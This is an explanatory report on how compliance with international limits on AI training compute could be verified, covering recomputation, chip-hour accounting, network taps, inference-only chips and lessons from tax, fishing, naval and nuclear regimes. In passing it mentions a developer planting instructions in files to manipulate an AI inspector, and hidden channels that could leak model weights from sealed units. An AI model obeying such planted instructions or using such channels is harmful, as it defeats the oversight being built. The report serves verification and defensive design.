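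Researchers have made progress since 2024, much of it described in *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft by Naci Cankaya of MIRI. One approach fixes the order of operations. Verde, a system that does this with higher-precision arithmetic, gets identical results from several types of Nvidia chip. Another approach accepts small differences and tests statistically whether they are too large to be noise. DiFR, a method that does this, can detect when an operator has run a model with lower-precision numbers than declared. Related work sharply reduced how much information could be hidden in the remaining differences.

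In a third approach, Cankaya reproduced the original rounding exactly, without changing how the developer runs its model. The verifier needs to know the type of chip, the weights, the software, how the chips divided the model, and the number of requests in each batch. Only the batch size changes while a model is in service, so the developer has to log just one extra number per step. Software can then imitate the original chip on different hardware. Cankaya demonstrated this for inference on a model with 4 billion parameters, using an emulator that he hadn't optimised for speed. Slow recomputation may be acceptable if the verifier checks only a small sample, but large training runs would be much more demanding to reproduce.

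### Accounting for every chip-hour

Recomputing declared work can't show what else the chips did. To check that, the verifier adds up the confirmed work and compares the total with what the chips could have done. Scher and Thiergart call this compute accounting. If too few chip-hours are unaccounted for to complete a forbidden run, no such run took place on those chips.

A data centre with 10,000 H100s provides 7.2 million GPU-hours in 30 days. If recomputation confirms 95 per cent of them, the other 360,000 are enough for about 5 × 10²³ FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation. Two months of unconfirmed hours would be enough for a training run that breaks MIRI's ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP, though they would hardly matter under a ceiling of 10²⁶.

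A developer can also exaggerate how long its declared work took. If a job ran at 40 per cent utilisation and the developer reports 30 per cent, the job used only three-quarters of the reported hours, and the chips were free for undeclared work the rest of the time. In the same data centre, this would hide about 2.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP a month. The verifier therefore has to know how fast each job should run on the developer's equipment, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem.

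Power meters and other sensors offer a partial check without access to code. In a demonstration Cankaya describes, an AI model used readings of power, memory use and temperature to judge whether chips were training a model or running one. Scher and Thiergart expect this kind of classification to be difficult when monitoring a state, which could design its secret work to look ordinary. It would work better if inspectors had temporary access to the code, so they could learn what readings each kind of work produces.

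Inspectors could make training impractical, instead of trying to recognise it, by slowing the links between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 128 chips with fast connections to each other but a very slow connection to everything else. Text needs little capacity, so if each chip produces a million tokens an hour and a token takes four bytes, the whole group sends about 140 kilobytes a second. To train a trillion-parameter model across many groups in the usual way, each group would have to send about two terabytes for every update of the weights, which would take 23 days over a link of one megabyte a second.

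This limit needs only minor changes to existing technology and no access to code, though inspectors would have to make sure that nobody added a faster cable. But decentralised training methods reduce how much data the groups have to exchange, and 128 H100s could reach 10²⁴ FLOP by themselves in about seven and a half months. Slow links therefore work better against very large runs than against runs just above a low ceiling.

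### Separate devices that watch the chips

A separate device could give the verifier more detail. Scher and Thiergart describe flexible hardware-enabled guarantees (FlexHEGs), which attach a secure processor to each AI chip. The processor can save snapshots of the chip's memory, compare them with the declared work and control which other chips it exchanges data with. An enclosure destroys the chip if it detects tampering. In November 2024 they estimated that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

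FlexHEGs could also enforce an agreement, for example by blocking connections that a large training run would need. Whoever controlled them might then be able to disable a rival's data centres. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action.

Getting both states to trust the secure processor is harder. It does less than an AI chip, so it may be easier to secure, but someone still has to design and manufacture it. Cankaya notes that researchers have sabotaged a chip by changing only the trace impurities in its silicon. This leaves the layout intact and is nearly impossible to detect, even with an electron microscope. Nuclear arms-control researchers spent three decades trying to build electronics that both sides could trust, and according to Cankaya, they succeeded only with extremely simple chips. He recommends that the field put little effort into mutually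 trusted AI processors.

### A system without a mutually trusted chip

In Cankaya's alternative, each side trusts only its own electronics. Both also have to trust a few simple optical parts, such as a splitter, which can be just two glass fibres fused together. Inspectors can examine these parts under a microscope.

A few hundred AI chips sit in a sealed unit, and all their communication with the outside passes through monitored links. At each link the verifier installs a network tap, a device that copies the traffic and calculates hashes of it. Only the hashes leave the site. A splitter also sends the tap's output to the developer, who recalculates the hashes and confirms that the tap isn't leaking anything else. The developer's equipment then converts the output from light to electricity and back, which removes any message hidden in the light itself. A second splitter lets the verifier's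 device confirm that the developer passed on the hashes unchanged.

The developer stores the traffic and a list of what it contained. At any later date, the verifier can choose some hashes at random and demand the matching traffic. The developer loads it into an isolated evaluation area in its own data centre, which contains at least three small clusters. The developer trusts one, the verifier another and a third party the last. Each cluster checks the traffic against the hashes, recomputes the work and checks whether it broke the rules. A result leaves the area only if all the clusters produce the same one, and it normally reveals little more than that the sample passed.

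Neither side has to trust even the fast AI chips in its own cluster. A simple device sends a chip the inputs for a piece of work, then compares the chip's output with the recorded result. The chip never receives the recorded result, so a corrupted chip can't fake a match.

The number of checks doesn't have to grow with the number of chips. If 3,000 random checks find nothing wrong, the verifier can be 95 per cent confident that at most 0.1 per cent of the records are false, however many records there are. But in a country with a million H100s, 0.1 per cent of the compute equals the output of 1,000 chips, which can perform 10²⁴ FLOP in a month. If 10,000 checks find nothing wrong, the limit falls to 0.03 per cent, or 300 chips, which would need more than three months for the same run. Each check must also be able to recognise a false record.

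Checking rules about the purpose of the work requires judgement as well as recomputation. Cankaya suggests that AI inspectors could read the samples inside the evaluation area, and cites a prototype that answers only "true", "false", "unsure" or "error". The developer could try to manipulate such an inspector by planting instructions in the files.

The tap design suits inference better than training, because a few hundred chips can serve a model by themselves, while training a large one may involve 100,000. For training, either the sealed perimeter would have to enclose the entire cluster, or the taps would have to handle the much faster links inside it. Engineers don't yet know whether they can build such taps quickly and cheaply.

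Information can also leave a sealed unit by radio, sound or the power line. Cankaya would use filters and jamming to keep these hidden channels below about a kilobit a second, because he considers blocking them completely much harder. At that speed, leaking the weights of a trillion-parameter model would take about 500 years. But a hidden model could still send out useful answers, since a kilobit a second carries more than 5 million tokens a day at 16 bits per token. The verifier's own equipment in the evaluation area needs much stricter shielding, because it handles the developer's secrets directly and even a few leaked bits might matter.

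Faults would be frequent enough to cause political trouble. If inspectors ran 3,000 checks a day and one in 10,000 failed for innocent reasons, they would see about 110 false alarms a year. Treating every failure as cheating would soon wreck the agreement, but dismissing them all would give cheats an excuse. Cankaya therefore wants the parties to test the system for typical faults in advance and agree on how to investigate them.

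Cryptography might one day replace the evaluation area. A zero-knowledge proof lets a developer show that a computation gave a certain result without revealing the private data used. One group took about 13 minutes on one chip to prove a single pass of 2,048 tokens through a 13-billion-parameter model. The pass itself normally takes well under a second. That may be fast enough for small samples, but such proofs use whole numbers and don't exactly reproduce the rounding of ordinary AI chips.

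Cankaya published his design to invite criticism and describes it as still at the design stage. It doesn't require new chips, and he aims for a system that can be installed in weeks or months for less than 10 per cent of the cost of the monitored hardware. No one has yet built the whole system or tried to cheat it.

### Six layers of verification

Since every method has weaknesses, Baker and colleagues recommend combining them. They describe six layers, each of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself if fully developed. One uses security features inside the AI chips. Two use external devices, namely network taps and analog sensors such as power meters. The other three are whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

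A party that cheats has to evade every layer of verification. If six layers each had a 50 per cent chance of detecting a violation and failed independently, the probability that at least one would detect it would be 1 − 0.5⁶, or about 98 per cent, so even weak layers would be worth having. Network taps can still work if someone has sabotaged the AI chips, and an engineer may report a secret project that every device has missed.

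In practice, some layers would fail together. Both kinds of external device probably need trusted clusters to analyse their data, so a flaw in those clusters could undermine both. A small and loyal team could defeat both whistleblower programmes and interviews. If the three technical layers always failed together, and the three layers based on people did too, the six would catch no more than two independent layers would, which is 75 per cent in this example. States would do better to use different suppliers and methods for each layer than to add more devices of the same kind.

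Baker and colleagues found a plausible solution to every technical problem they identified, but many of the technologies don't exist yet or haven't faced serious attempts to defeat them. They expect states could get around the chip and device layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers based on people could start with little preparation, though nobody knows how well they would work.

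### Chips that can't train new models

Another option is to replace the chips with ones that can't be used for training, so that inspectors have less to check. In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers in the US, the UK and Canada proposed this as a "hardwired pause". Two of them, the statistician William Fithian and the philosopher Wesley Holliday, explained it in the Nautilus article *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*. Factories would stop making chips that can train frontier models and make inference-only chips instead. These would restrict the operations that training needs, and might run only models that had passed agreed safety tests.

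Some designs would go further and build one approved model's weights into the chip. Such chips already exist, according to *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, a Mint article by three of the researchers. Few customers want them today because better models soon make the built-in one outdated, but a pause on new models would remove this drawback.

While factories prepared to make the new chips, governments would register the existing ones and check that nobody used them for frontier training. They would then phase out the old chips as the new ones became plentiful. The pause would last about ten years, or possibly longer if training efficiency improved slowly. Scientists could still use training-capable chips for declared research at internationally governed sites.

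The plan therefore still requires verifying existing chips. Fithian says that "the verification tools are still being developed" and will take time to become reliable. He considers the problem manageable because a violation would have to be enormous. By his estimate, training OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra took more than 100,000 chips for four to six months. Shavit's formula supports his view. If a secret run used 100,000 of a country's million chips, inspecting 24 chips a month would give a 90 per cent chance of finding one of them, assuming the same rate of snapshots as before.

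That advantage would shrink during a ten-year pause. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ after ten years. Eight H100s could train it in less than a week. Efficiency would probably improve more slowly during a pause, because researchers would have fewer chips for experiments, but a small hidden stock of old chips would still become more dangerous every year.

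Chips designed for inference don't necessarily prevent training. MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report cites existing products from Groq and a chip called Sohu. These would probably train models inefficiently, if at all, but a determined state might still manage to use them for training. A chip for a treaty would have to be designed specifically to block training.

Developers could also use inference-only chips for much of the computation in reinforcement learning. If a model generates ten tokens for every one used in training, about three-quarters of the computation is inference. A developer could do that part on inference-only chips and update the weights on a much smaller number of old chips. A chip that ran only approved weights would prevent this, because each update produces weights that nobody has approved. Even approved models could write training data or help design better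 algorithms for use after the pause.

The researchers acknowledge other difficulties in Mint. The pause may fail if governments miss too many existing chips or can't monitor the factories strictly. Companies that own the approved models could become monopolists, since nobody could train a rival. American and Chinese leaders may not be patient enough to keep cooperating for a decade.

### How soon states could use these methods

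The table compares how ready the methods are. Most of the estimates behind it come from people developing or promoting the methods, and few of the methods have faced an opponent trying to beat them.

| Method | Readiness | What the verifier learns | Known tests against a determined opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras on site | Could start almost immediately | Number and type of chips | In arms control, not for AI |
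| Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence | Usable with little preparation | Whatever people reveal or agencies discover | In other fields, with uncertain results |
| Weight snapshots and chip inspections | Design | Hashes, then details of the run | None |
| Proof-of-learning | Research method | Data, settings and weights, unless a trusted cluster hides them | Researchers forged proofs |
| Exact recomputation of inference | Demonstrated on a small model | Whether the recorded output is genuine | None |
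| Power and activity sensors | Early demonstrations | The probable type of work | None, and robustness is a known difficulty |
| Slow links between groups of chips | Minor changes to existing technology | Almost nothing about the work | None |
| FlexHEGs | Under two years to design and test one version, by a 2024 estimate | Whether the work matches the declaration | None |
| Network taps without a trusted chip | Working draft, with most parts available | Hashes, then a verdict on each sample | None |
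| Zero-knowledge proofs | Work on mid-sized models, but slowly | Little beyond whether the claim is true | None for this use |
| Inference-only chips | Some exist, but not at the necessary scale | That large-scale training is impractical on these chips | None |

In *Verification for International AI Governance*, an Oxford-led report, Harack, Trager and colleagues conclude that states can't yet verify rules on data-centre computation but could after five years of serious effort. They assume that decentralised training will work well, algorithms will improve quickly, and the rules will cover even secret military uses of AI. One scheme they consider workable would put simple verification devices in every data centre and recompute sensitive work, without revealing it, in a shared data centre that both sides have inspected.

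Scher and Thiergart sound more optimistic. They think states could probably verify many agreements even if they had to do it very soon, although most of the methods they studied need years of research first. The two reports conflict less than they seem to, because Scher and Thiergart assume governments could make up for missing technology by granting more access. MIRI says in-person inspections could begin almost immediately. Scher also co-wrote the Oxford report, so the reports' points of agreement are not independent evidence.

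How long states would have to wait for verification therefore depends partly on what they agree to. They could check a complete halt to large-scale training soonest, by putting registered chips behind slow links and having inspectors watch the cables, without reading any code. They would have to wait much longer to check a 15 per cent cap on capabilities R&D, because even perfect recomputation would show only which program ran and what it produced. The two governments would still have to agree on whether the work was capabilities research.

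## What happened when other fields limited or paid for inputs

Nobody has verified a binding limit on AI compute, so most of the evidence about how well such limits work comes from other fields. Tax breaks for research and limits on fishing, warships and nuclear material all have long records. The tax breaks resemble a floor on safety compute, because the government rewards firms for reporting enough research, while the other three resemble ceilings.

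### Tax breaks for research

China's InnoCom programme cuts the income tax rate to 15 per cent for companies that spend a large enough share of their sales on research and development (R&D). Other domestic firms paid 33 per cent until 2008 and 25 per cent afterwards. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2021) used the tax returns of about 300,000 manufacturers a year to estimate how much of the R&D they reported was real.

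In 2008 the government replaced a single threshold of 5 per cent of sales with three thresholds for firms of different sizes. Each size group then clustered just above its own threshold and nowhere else, as we would expect if the tax break was driving what firms reported. Large foreign-owned firms provide another test. They already paid low taxes before 2008 and didn't cluster at the threshold, but once the reform ended their special rates, they clustered at 3 per cent like other large firms.

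Chen and colleagues looked for relabelling in firms' administrative expenses, which in Chinese accounting include R&D along with items such as business travel and office equipment. At each threshold, administrative expenses other than R&D dropped abruptly. A firm that does more research has no obvious reason to need much less travel, so the drop suggests that firms were relabelling some of these expenses as R&D.

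| Annual sales (yuan) | R&D threshold, share of sales | Rise in reported R&D near the threshold, 2011 | Drop in other administrative expenses, share of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 million | 6% | 10% | 1.4% |
| 50 to 200 million | 4% | 17% | 1.3% |
| Over 200 million | 3% | 25% | 0.8% |

The drops are equivalent to 23 to 33 per cent of the R&D that each group had to report. They don't directly measure relabelling, because the firms that chose to join the programme differed from those that didn't. Chen and colleagues therefore built a model in which each firm can do more research, relabel other spending or stay below the threshold, and adjusted it until the simulated firms behaved like the large firms in the data. In the model, firms that joined the programme relabelled 24.2 per cent of their reported R&D on average. A tenth of them relabelled less than 4.3 per cent and another tenth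 more than 42.3 per cent. The median firm also increased its real R&D by 16.4 per cent.

Some of the drop could have an innocent explanation, such as firms recording their research costs more carefully. When Chen and colleagues assumed that a quarter of the drop had such an explanation, their other estimates barely changed.

Chinese firms apparently didn't invent spending or understate their sales. China's value-added tax gives officials the invoices that a firm exchanges with its suppliers and customers, so a fictitious purchase is hard to hide. An invoice for office equipment proves that the firm bought the equipment, but not that researchers used it. Similarly, an AI auditor could use a cloud provider's bill to confirm that a developer bought compute, but not how the developer used it.

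In the model, a firm that relabels other spending as R&D faces an expected penalty proportional to e^(6.8δ) − 1, where δ is the relabelled share of its reported R&D. The expected penalty is small when little is relabelled but rises steeply, and is more than 14 times as large at 40 per cent as at 10 per cent. Firms that would find it hardest to expand real research relabel the most, and larger tax cuts lead to more relabelling.

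The usual alternative to a threshold is a tax credit for each extra unit of R&D, which can become very expensive if firms relabel other spending as R&D. Suppose a firm raises its real R&D from 100 to 105, but 24 per cent of what it reports is relabelled. It reports 138, so the government pays for an increase of 38 when the real increase is 5. Chen and colleagues find that a credit would be much cheaper than InnoCom if firms were honest, but more expensive if they relabelled as much as they do under InnoCom. They expect more relabelling under a credit because officials would have to audit every firm, whereas InnoCom lets them concentrate on those that apply. AI regulators could also concentrate on a few firms, since only a few companies train the largest models.

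#### Random audits in the UK

Without random audits, estimates of error and fraud can be far too low, as the UK found with its R&D tax relief. HMRC, the tax authority, had estimated that error and fraud made up 3.6 per cent of the relief's cost. It then inspected a random sample of small firms' claims from 2020–21 and raised the estimate for that year to 16.7 per cent, according to ICAEW, a professional body for accountants.

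HMRC's *Approach to Research and Development tax reliefs 2023 to 2024* (2024) reports that a second sample gave 17.6 per cent, or £1.3 billion, for the following year. About half of small firms' claims were at least partly wrong, and 30 per cent were entirely wrong. Most of this was probably not deliberate, since HMRC found signs of fraud in fewer than 10 per cent of the claims it sampled. HMRC gives the example of a restaurant whose adviser persuades it that developing recipes counts as research. The restaurant receives £4,000, of which the adviser keeps £1,600.

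HMRC increased its R&D compliance staff from about 100 to more than 500. It now requires every claim to describe the work and name a responsible company officer and any advisers. The government has also largely stopped advisers from receiving the payments directly. The number of claims fell by about a fifth in a year, and fell sharply among restaurants, hotels and entertainment companies. The NAO, which audits the government's accounts, reports a revised error and fraud estimate of 9.9 per cent for 2022–23. But it would not give HMRC's 2025–26 spending a clean audit opinion, partly because of R&D tax relief.

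### Limits on fishing boats, days and gear

Fishery regulators can limit the catch or the inputs crews use to make it. The total catch depends on the number of boats, the days each spends fishing and how much each catches in a day. Cutting the number of boats by 20 per cent does not reduce the total catch if the remaining boats fish as many days as before and catch 25 per cent more a day. Owners usually respond to such limits by enlarging the boats they are still allowed to run and fitting them with stronger engines and better equipment, which economists call capital stuffing.

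In the Pacific halibut fishery, an extreme case, regulators set a total catch and shortened the season to stay within it, so each crew had to catch as much as possible before the season closed. The season shrank from about 125 days in 1975 to about 25 by 1980. By the late 1980s thousands of boats were racing each other in openings of two or three days. To take the same catch in 3 days as in 125, a fleet must catch about 40 times as much per day. IPHC's *Regulations of the Pacific Halibut Fishery* (1993), from the commission that manages the fishery, attributes the short seasons to more efficient gear and a growing fleet.

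Several studies have measured how far fishing fleets can replace restricted inputs with unrestricted ones. Dupont (1991), in *Testing for Input Substitution in a Regulated Fishery*, measured how the use of unrestricted inputs responds to the restricted one, because the usual measures assume a firm can vary all its inputs, which isn't true when a regulator fixes one of them. She found that salmon crews in British Columbia could substitute on two types of vessel. Daouli, Demoussis and Fousekis, in *An Empirical Investigation of the Input Substitutability*, compared labour, capital, gear and consumables in Greek fleets. They found that both the inshore and open-sea fleets could use more of the inputs that regulators left unrestricted, and that the inshore fleet could do so much more.

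A limit can also have unwanted effects across an industry. Da-Rocha, Sempere and colleagues, in *Input controls and overcapitalization*, modelled a cap on working hours per vessel in Spain's Mediterranean fisheries. In their model, the cap keeps less productive boats in business, so the number of boats rises while total employment, wages and the fishery's earnings fall. A limit on each AI company's compute might similarly leave room for more companies, so a regulator who cared about total compute would have to limit that too.

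#### Catch quotas as the alternative

Canada limited the number of halibut boats in 1979, then gave each boat its own catch quota in 1991. Alaska later adopted individual quotas too. A crew with a guaranteed share gains little from racing other boats to the fish. If owners can trade quotas, those with surplus boats can sell their share and leave. Better gear doesn't raise the catch allowed under a quota, whereas a regulator who limits boats or fishing days has to keep tightening the limit as gear improves.

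Fishing crews can evade quotas too, because inspectors at a dock weigh only the fish that crews land. In New England's trawl fishery, crews threw back fish caught beyond the limit and switched to other species in ways that regulators hadn't expected. Evasion became widespread, and by 1981 hardly anyone was enforcing the rules. Throwing fish back can defeat the purpose of a quota, since many of them die.

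Setting a catch limit also requires knowing how many fish can be caught without depleting the stock. Regulators of tropical fisheries often limit inputs instead, as contract theory would suggest, because they can't estimate the stocks of so many species and have few people to monitor landings.

Regulating AI developers is more like regulating the tropical fishery than the halibut fleet. Nobody can measure a model's capabilities the way a catch is weighed at a dock, and a company could keep its best model out of testing, just as a crew can throw fish overboard before the weighing. But better algorithms get more capability from a fixed number of chips, as better gear lets a fixed number of boats catch more fish, which is another reason to combine limits on compute with tests.

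### The naval treaties of 1922 and 1930

At the Washington conference of 1921–22, the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy agreed to limit their navies by weight. The United States and Britain could each keep 525,000 tons of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers), according to a reference article by EBSCO. Japan could keep three-fifths as much, and France and Italy a third each. The treaty also capped the total tonnage of aircraft carriers and limited most individual carriers to 27,000 tons, according to the text reproduced by ibiblio.

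The negotiators first had to define a ship's weight. A navy that operates across the Pacific needs more fuel than one that stays in the Mediterranean, so counting fuel would have put the Americans at a disadvantage. They settled on "standard displacement", the weight of a ship with its crew, weapons, ammunition and stores but without fuel or reserve water for its boilers. Naval Gazing (2018), a naval history site, notes that no ship was ever in this condition. An inspector would have had to measure a ship's actual displacement and then subtract the weight of the fuel and reserve boiler water on board.

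Navies cheated extensively on the tonnage limits, and no treaty inspector had the right to check their ships. Naval Gazing calls Japan's Mogami-class cruisers probably the worst case. A few thousand extra tons of armour and machinery are hard to see from outside, and a government that designed a ship within the limit could add weight during construction.

Navies could legally get round the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty by building types of ship whose total tonnage it didn't cap, such as cruisers. The treaty limited cruisers to 10,000 tons each but didn't limit their number, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*. *Treaty Cruiser*, a history of the ships that resulted, recounts that the United States had proposed a cap on the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and similar craft. The other powers didn't accept it, and navies went on to build large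 cruisers up to the 10,000-ton limit.

The London treaty of 1930 closed much of this gap for the three largest navies, but by then they had had eight years to build outside the limits. EBSCO's *London Naval Treaty* lists heavy cruiser allowances of 180,000 tons for the United States, 146,800 for Britain and 108,400 for Japan, along with allowances for light cruisers. NavWeaps' text of the *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* shows that the new treaty also restricted the guns on aircraft carriers of 10,000 tons or less, which the 1922 limits had not covered. The 1930 treaty didn't last long either, partly because Japan resented its lower allowances.

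The limit on the largest ships nevertheless removed many of them. *Washington Naval Treaty of 1922* (2025), a set of slides by the naval wargaming group Admiralty Trilogy, says the treaty required the five powers to scrap over 1.6 million tons of capital ships, including new ones. That was almost as much as the roughly 1.7 million tons they were allowed to keep between them. The slides are a weaker source than an official record, but nobody disputes that the powers scrapped many battleships and cancelled others under construction. Battleships take years to build, only a few shipyards can build them, and rivals can easily see whether one still exists. The treaty worked better when compliance meant the absence of a whole ship than when it depended on a ship's exact weight.

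### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that countries don't turn civilian nuclear material into weapons. Its basic method is bookkeeping. For each part of a plant and each period, inspectors calculate

missing material = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check the entries in a plant's nuclear material records by measuring samples, and use seals and cameras to make sure nobody moves material between visits. This works well for fuel rods, which inspectors can count, but less well for plutonium dissolved in tanks and pipes. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and the measurements are off by 1 per cent, 80 kilograms could be missing without anyone knowing for sure, and the IAEA assumes that 8 kilograms is enough for a bomb. Chips are easier to account for in this respect,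 because they come in whole units with serial numbers.

Iraq had declared highly enriched uranium in its research reactor fuel. Its secret weapons programme included a crash plan to extract this uranium and turn it into metal by April 1991, but air raids stopped the work that January. The IAEA later judged that the plan would have involved a "blatant and readily detectable violation". Inspectors checking the declared fuel would have found it missing at their next visit, though perhaps too late to prevent Iraq from using it.

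The bookkeeping couldn't detect uranium that Iraq had never declared. For years the press had speculated about secret work, but "no hard information was available" to the inspectors, according to an article in the IAEA's bulletin. After Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, UN resolutions gave inspectors far greater powers, and other governments gave them intelligence. Using satellite or aerial images, the inspectors asked to see an army barracks to which Iraq had moved equipment from a secret enrichment plant. Iraq obstructed them, but after a visit by the IAEA's director general, it admitted on 7 July to undeclared programmes for converting and enriching uranium.

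Iraq denied any work on the weapon itself until October 1991, according to FAS, a US research group. Iraq released much more information in August 1995, after Hussein Kamel, the general in charge of the crash programme, left the country. By then inspectors had been working in Iraq for four years with powers that no country would normally accept.

Iraq and North Korea showed that the IAEA "was not equipped to detect undeclared nuclear activities", according to PNNL, a US government laboratory. The IAEA's board concluded that inspectors had to check whether a country's declaration was complete as well as correct, according to FDD (2021), a US think tank. Inspectors could do some of this under existing agreements but needed new legal authority for the rest. The Additional Protocol of May 1997 provided that authority, and requires countries to provide more information and give inspectors access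 to more places. Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung's *Additional Protocol Adopted* notes that joining it is voluntary, and several countries have refused. A country that wants to hide something has an obvious reason to refuse.

### Relabelling, substitution and hidden stocks

In each field, inspectors had the least trouble with things that someone had declared and that others could count or confirm independently. Chinese officials could compare a firm's sales with its customers' invoices, rival navies could count battleships, and nuclear inspectors could count fuel rods. But inspectors could know that an expense or a ship existed without knowing whether the expense had paid for research or how much the ship weighed. Half of small UK firms' research claims were wrong even though HMRC had every claim on file, and navies misstated the weight of ships that everyone could see.

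How people evaded a rule depended largely on which methods the rule and its inspectors made difficult. Invoices made it hard for Chinese firms to invent spending, so they relabelled real spending. Fishing crews couldn't easily hide a boat from a port official, but they could legally buy a bigger engine. Iraq couldn't remove declared fuel for long without detection, so it built a separate programme. An AI company with a complete inventory and an honest cloud provider would probably cheat by mislabelling its computing jobs, while a state that expects inspectors in its known data centres has more reason to build a secret one.

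Blocking one way around a limit also makes others more attractive. The 1930 naval treaty limited cruisers but did nothing about countries misdeclaring the weight of their ships, which became more tempting once more classes of ship had a limit.

The rules still had some use despite these failures. If AI companies relabelled as much as the Chinese firms did, a 25 per cent floor on safety compute would still produce a real share of about 19 per cent. That might be acceptable, depending on how much safety work the companies would have done anyway. But a similar shortfall in compliance with a ban on large training runs would mean that someone had trained a forbidden model.

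The record probably makes limits look more reliable than they are, because it includes only the cheating that someone found. Britain discovered the scale of its problem through random audits. The inspectors who exposed Iraq's programme had exceptional powers because Iraq had lost a war.

### Where compute is different

Chips lose value much faster than ships or nuclear material. A battleship could serve for decades, and half of any stock of plutonium-239 will remain after 24,000 years. AI chips typically last a few years, so a country that hid chips today would have to keep replacing them. If a tenth of the chips failed each year, 59 per cent would still work after five years. Inspectors who controlled new production could therefore wait for much of an undeclared stock to wear out, which nuclear inspectors can't do. The wait would help less if better algorithms made the surviving chips more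 useful.

The same chip can do permitted work in the morning and forbidden work in the afternoon. Making a bomb from reactor fuel requires removing the fuel and processing it chemically, which leaves a gap in the accounts, but a company can borrow 10,000 chips from its customers for a month and return them all. In this respect, a GPU-hour is more like a fishing boat's day at sea than a kilogram of uranium, because an inspector who arrives later can't reconstruct how it was used if nobody recorded it. Counting chips once or twice a year can verify a limit on how many a country owns, but verifying a limit on how it uses them requires continuous records.

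A breach is also harder to undo in AI. A fisheries regulator can deduct a tonne of halibut caught over the limit from next year's quota, and a tax authority can reclaim money. A forbidden model can be copied as soon as its training ends, and deducting the compute from the developer's next allowance wouldn't remove the copies.

AI regulators would also have less time to correct their mistakes. Canada took 12 years to move from limiting halibut boats to setting individual quotas, the naval powers took eight to limit cruiser tonnage, and the Additional Protocol came six years after the discoveries in Iraq. If the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of 3 each year, it would fall by a factor of 729 in six years. HMRC published its measured error rate for 2021–22 in July 2024, and an AI auditor who took that long would be reporting on models their developers had already replaced.

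## Making a breach costly and the commitment credible

An auditor who can detect a breach deters it only if the penalty makes cheating a bad bargain. Let p be the chance that the auditor catches the breach in time, F what the penalty costs the cheat, and G what the cheat gains. Cheating doesn't pay if

p × F > G.

This assumes that the cheater keeps the gain even after detection, as a developer would if it had already copied a forbidden model. If the auditor can take the gain away, for instance by having the model deleted before anyone uses it, the cheater profits only from breaches that the auditor misses. The condition is then p × F > (1 − p) × G.

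If an auditor has a 10 per cent chance of detecting a breach each fortnight, independently of other fortnights, the chance of detecting it within n fortnights is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. The table applies this formula to a breach worth $1 billion.

| Time available | Chance of detection | Penalty needed if the cheat keeps the gain | Penalty needed if the cheat loses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 weeks | 19% | $5.3 billion | $4.3 billion |
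| 12 weeks | 47% | $2.1 billion | $1.1 billion |
| 26 weeks | 75% | $1.3 billion | $0.3 billion |
| 1 year | 94% | $1.1 billion | $0.07 billion |

A developer with 100,000 H100s could finish a 10²⁶ FLOP run in about the time in the first row. The auditor would very probably find the run within a year, but would have less than one chance in five of finding it before the run finished. To catch 90 per cent of breaches within twelve weeks, the auditor would need a 32 per cent chance of detecting a breach each fortnight. If half of all breaches are of a kind that the auditor can't recognise, the chance of finding a breach within a year drops to 47 per cent, and further audits can't raise it above 50 per cent.

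The gain may be far more than $1 billion. According to Clubic's *Les géants de l'IA veulent ralentir*, Anthropic and OpenAI filed for stock market listings in the summer of 2026 at valuations of $1 trillion or more. A breach that raised such a valuation by 1 per cent would be worth $10 billion, and if the chance of detection were 19 per cent, deterring it would take a penalty of $53 billion. Few regulators could collect that, so they would do better to improve early detection or to threaten something other than money, such as the company's permission to run its chips.

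A floor on safety compute is much easier to enforce. At $2 per GPU-hour, a company that falls 10 million GPU-hours short saves $20 million. It can make up the hours later, so detecting the shortfall within a year is soon enough. A penalty of $22 million would remove the gain.

Nobody can fine a great power in the same way. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, considers a treaty whose members can't switch off each other's AI development. He expects them to comply mainly because a breach would damage their reputation, which matters more to a state that still gains from trading with the others. A treaty with such a weak penalty needs a high chance of detecting breaches early.

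### Words, quantities and dates

One test of these ideas is the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a single page that President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as voluntary. The accord has four layers: internal controls on a model's dangerous capabilities, an internal team to make sure the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

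CFIUS is the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks. By law, any agreement it makes with a company to reduce such risks must be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, former CFIUS deputy director Connor Martin applies this test to the accord. The signatories wrote that they "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers, and Martin says any government lawyer would strike out both words because nobody could show that a company had broken such a promise. He found "will" only at the end, where the companies promise to meet regularly to set standards.

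The text is slightly firmer than that. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a sentence near the end where the signatories say that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". But the original accord has no deadlines, and The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) points out that it has no stated consequences for a company that ignores it. Full compliance wouldn't slow anyone down either, because none of the four layers limits compute.

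The companies agreed to some deadlines on 3 December, when they met the administration's AI task force. By 31 December 2026, according to CNA (2026), they would form the internal team, hire the external auditor and announce how they would put the internal controls in place. They committed to minimum standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. By the same date, each company "will aim to" have its board committee meet and review compliance.

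These deadlines make part of the accord verifiable, because on 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor. The promise about the board is weaker, since a company whose committee never met could still say it had aimed to hold the meeting.

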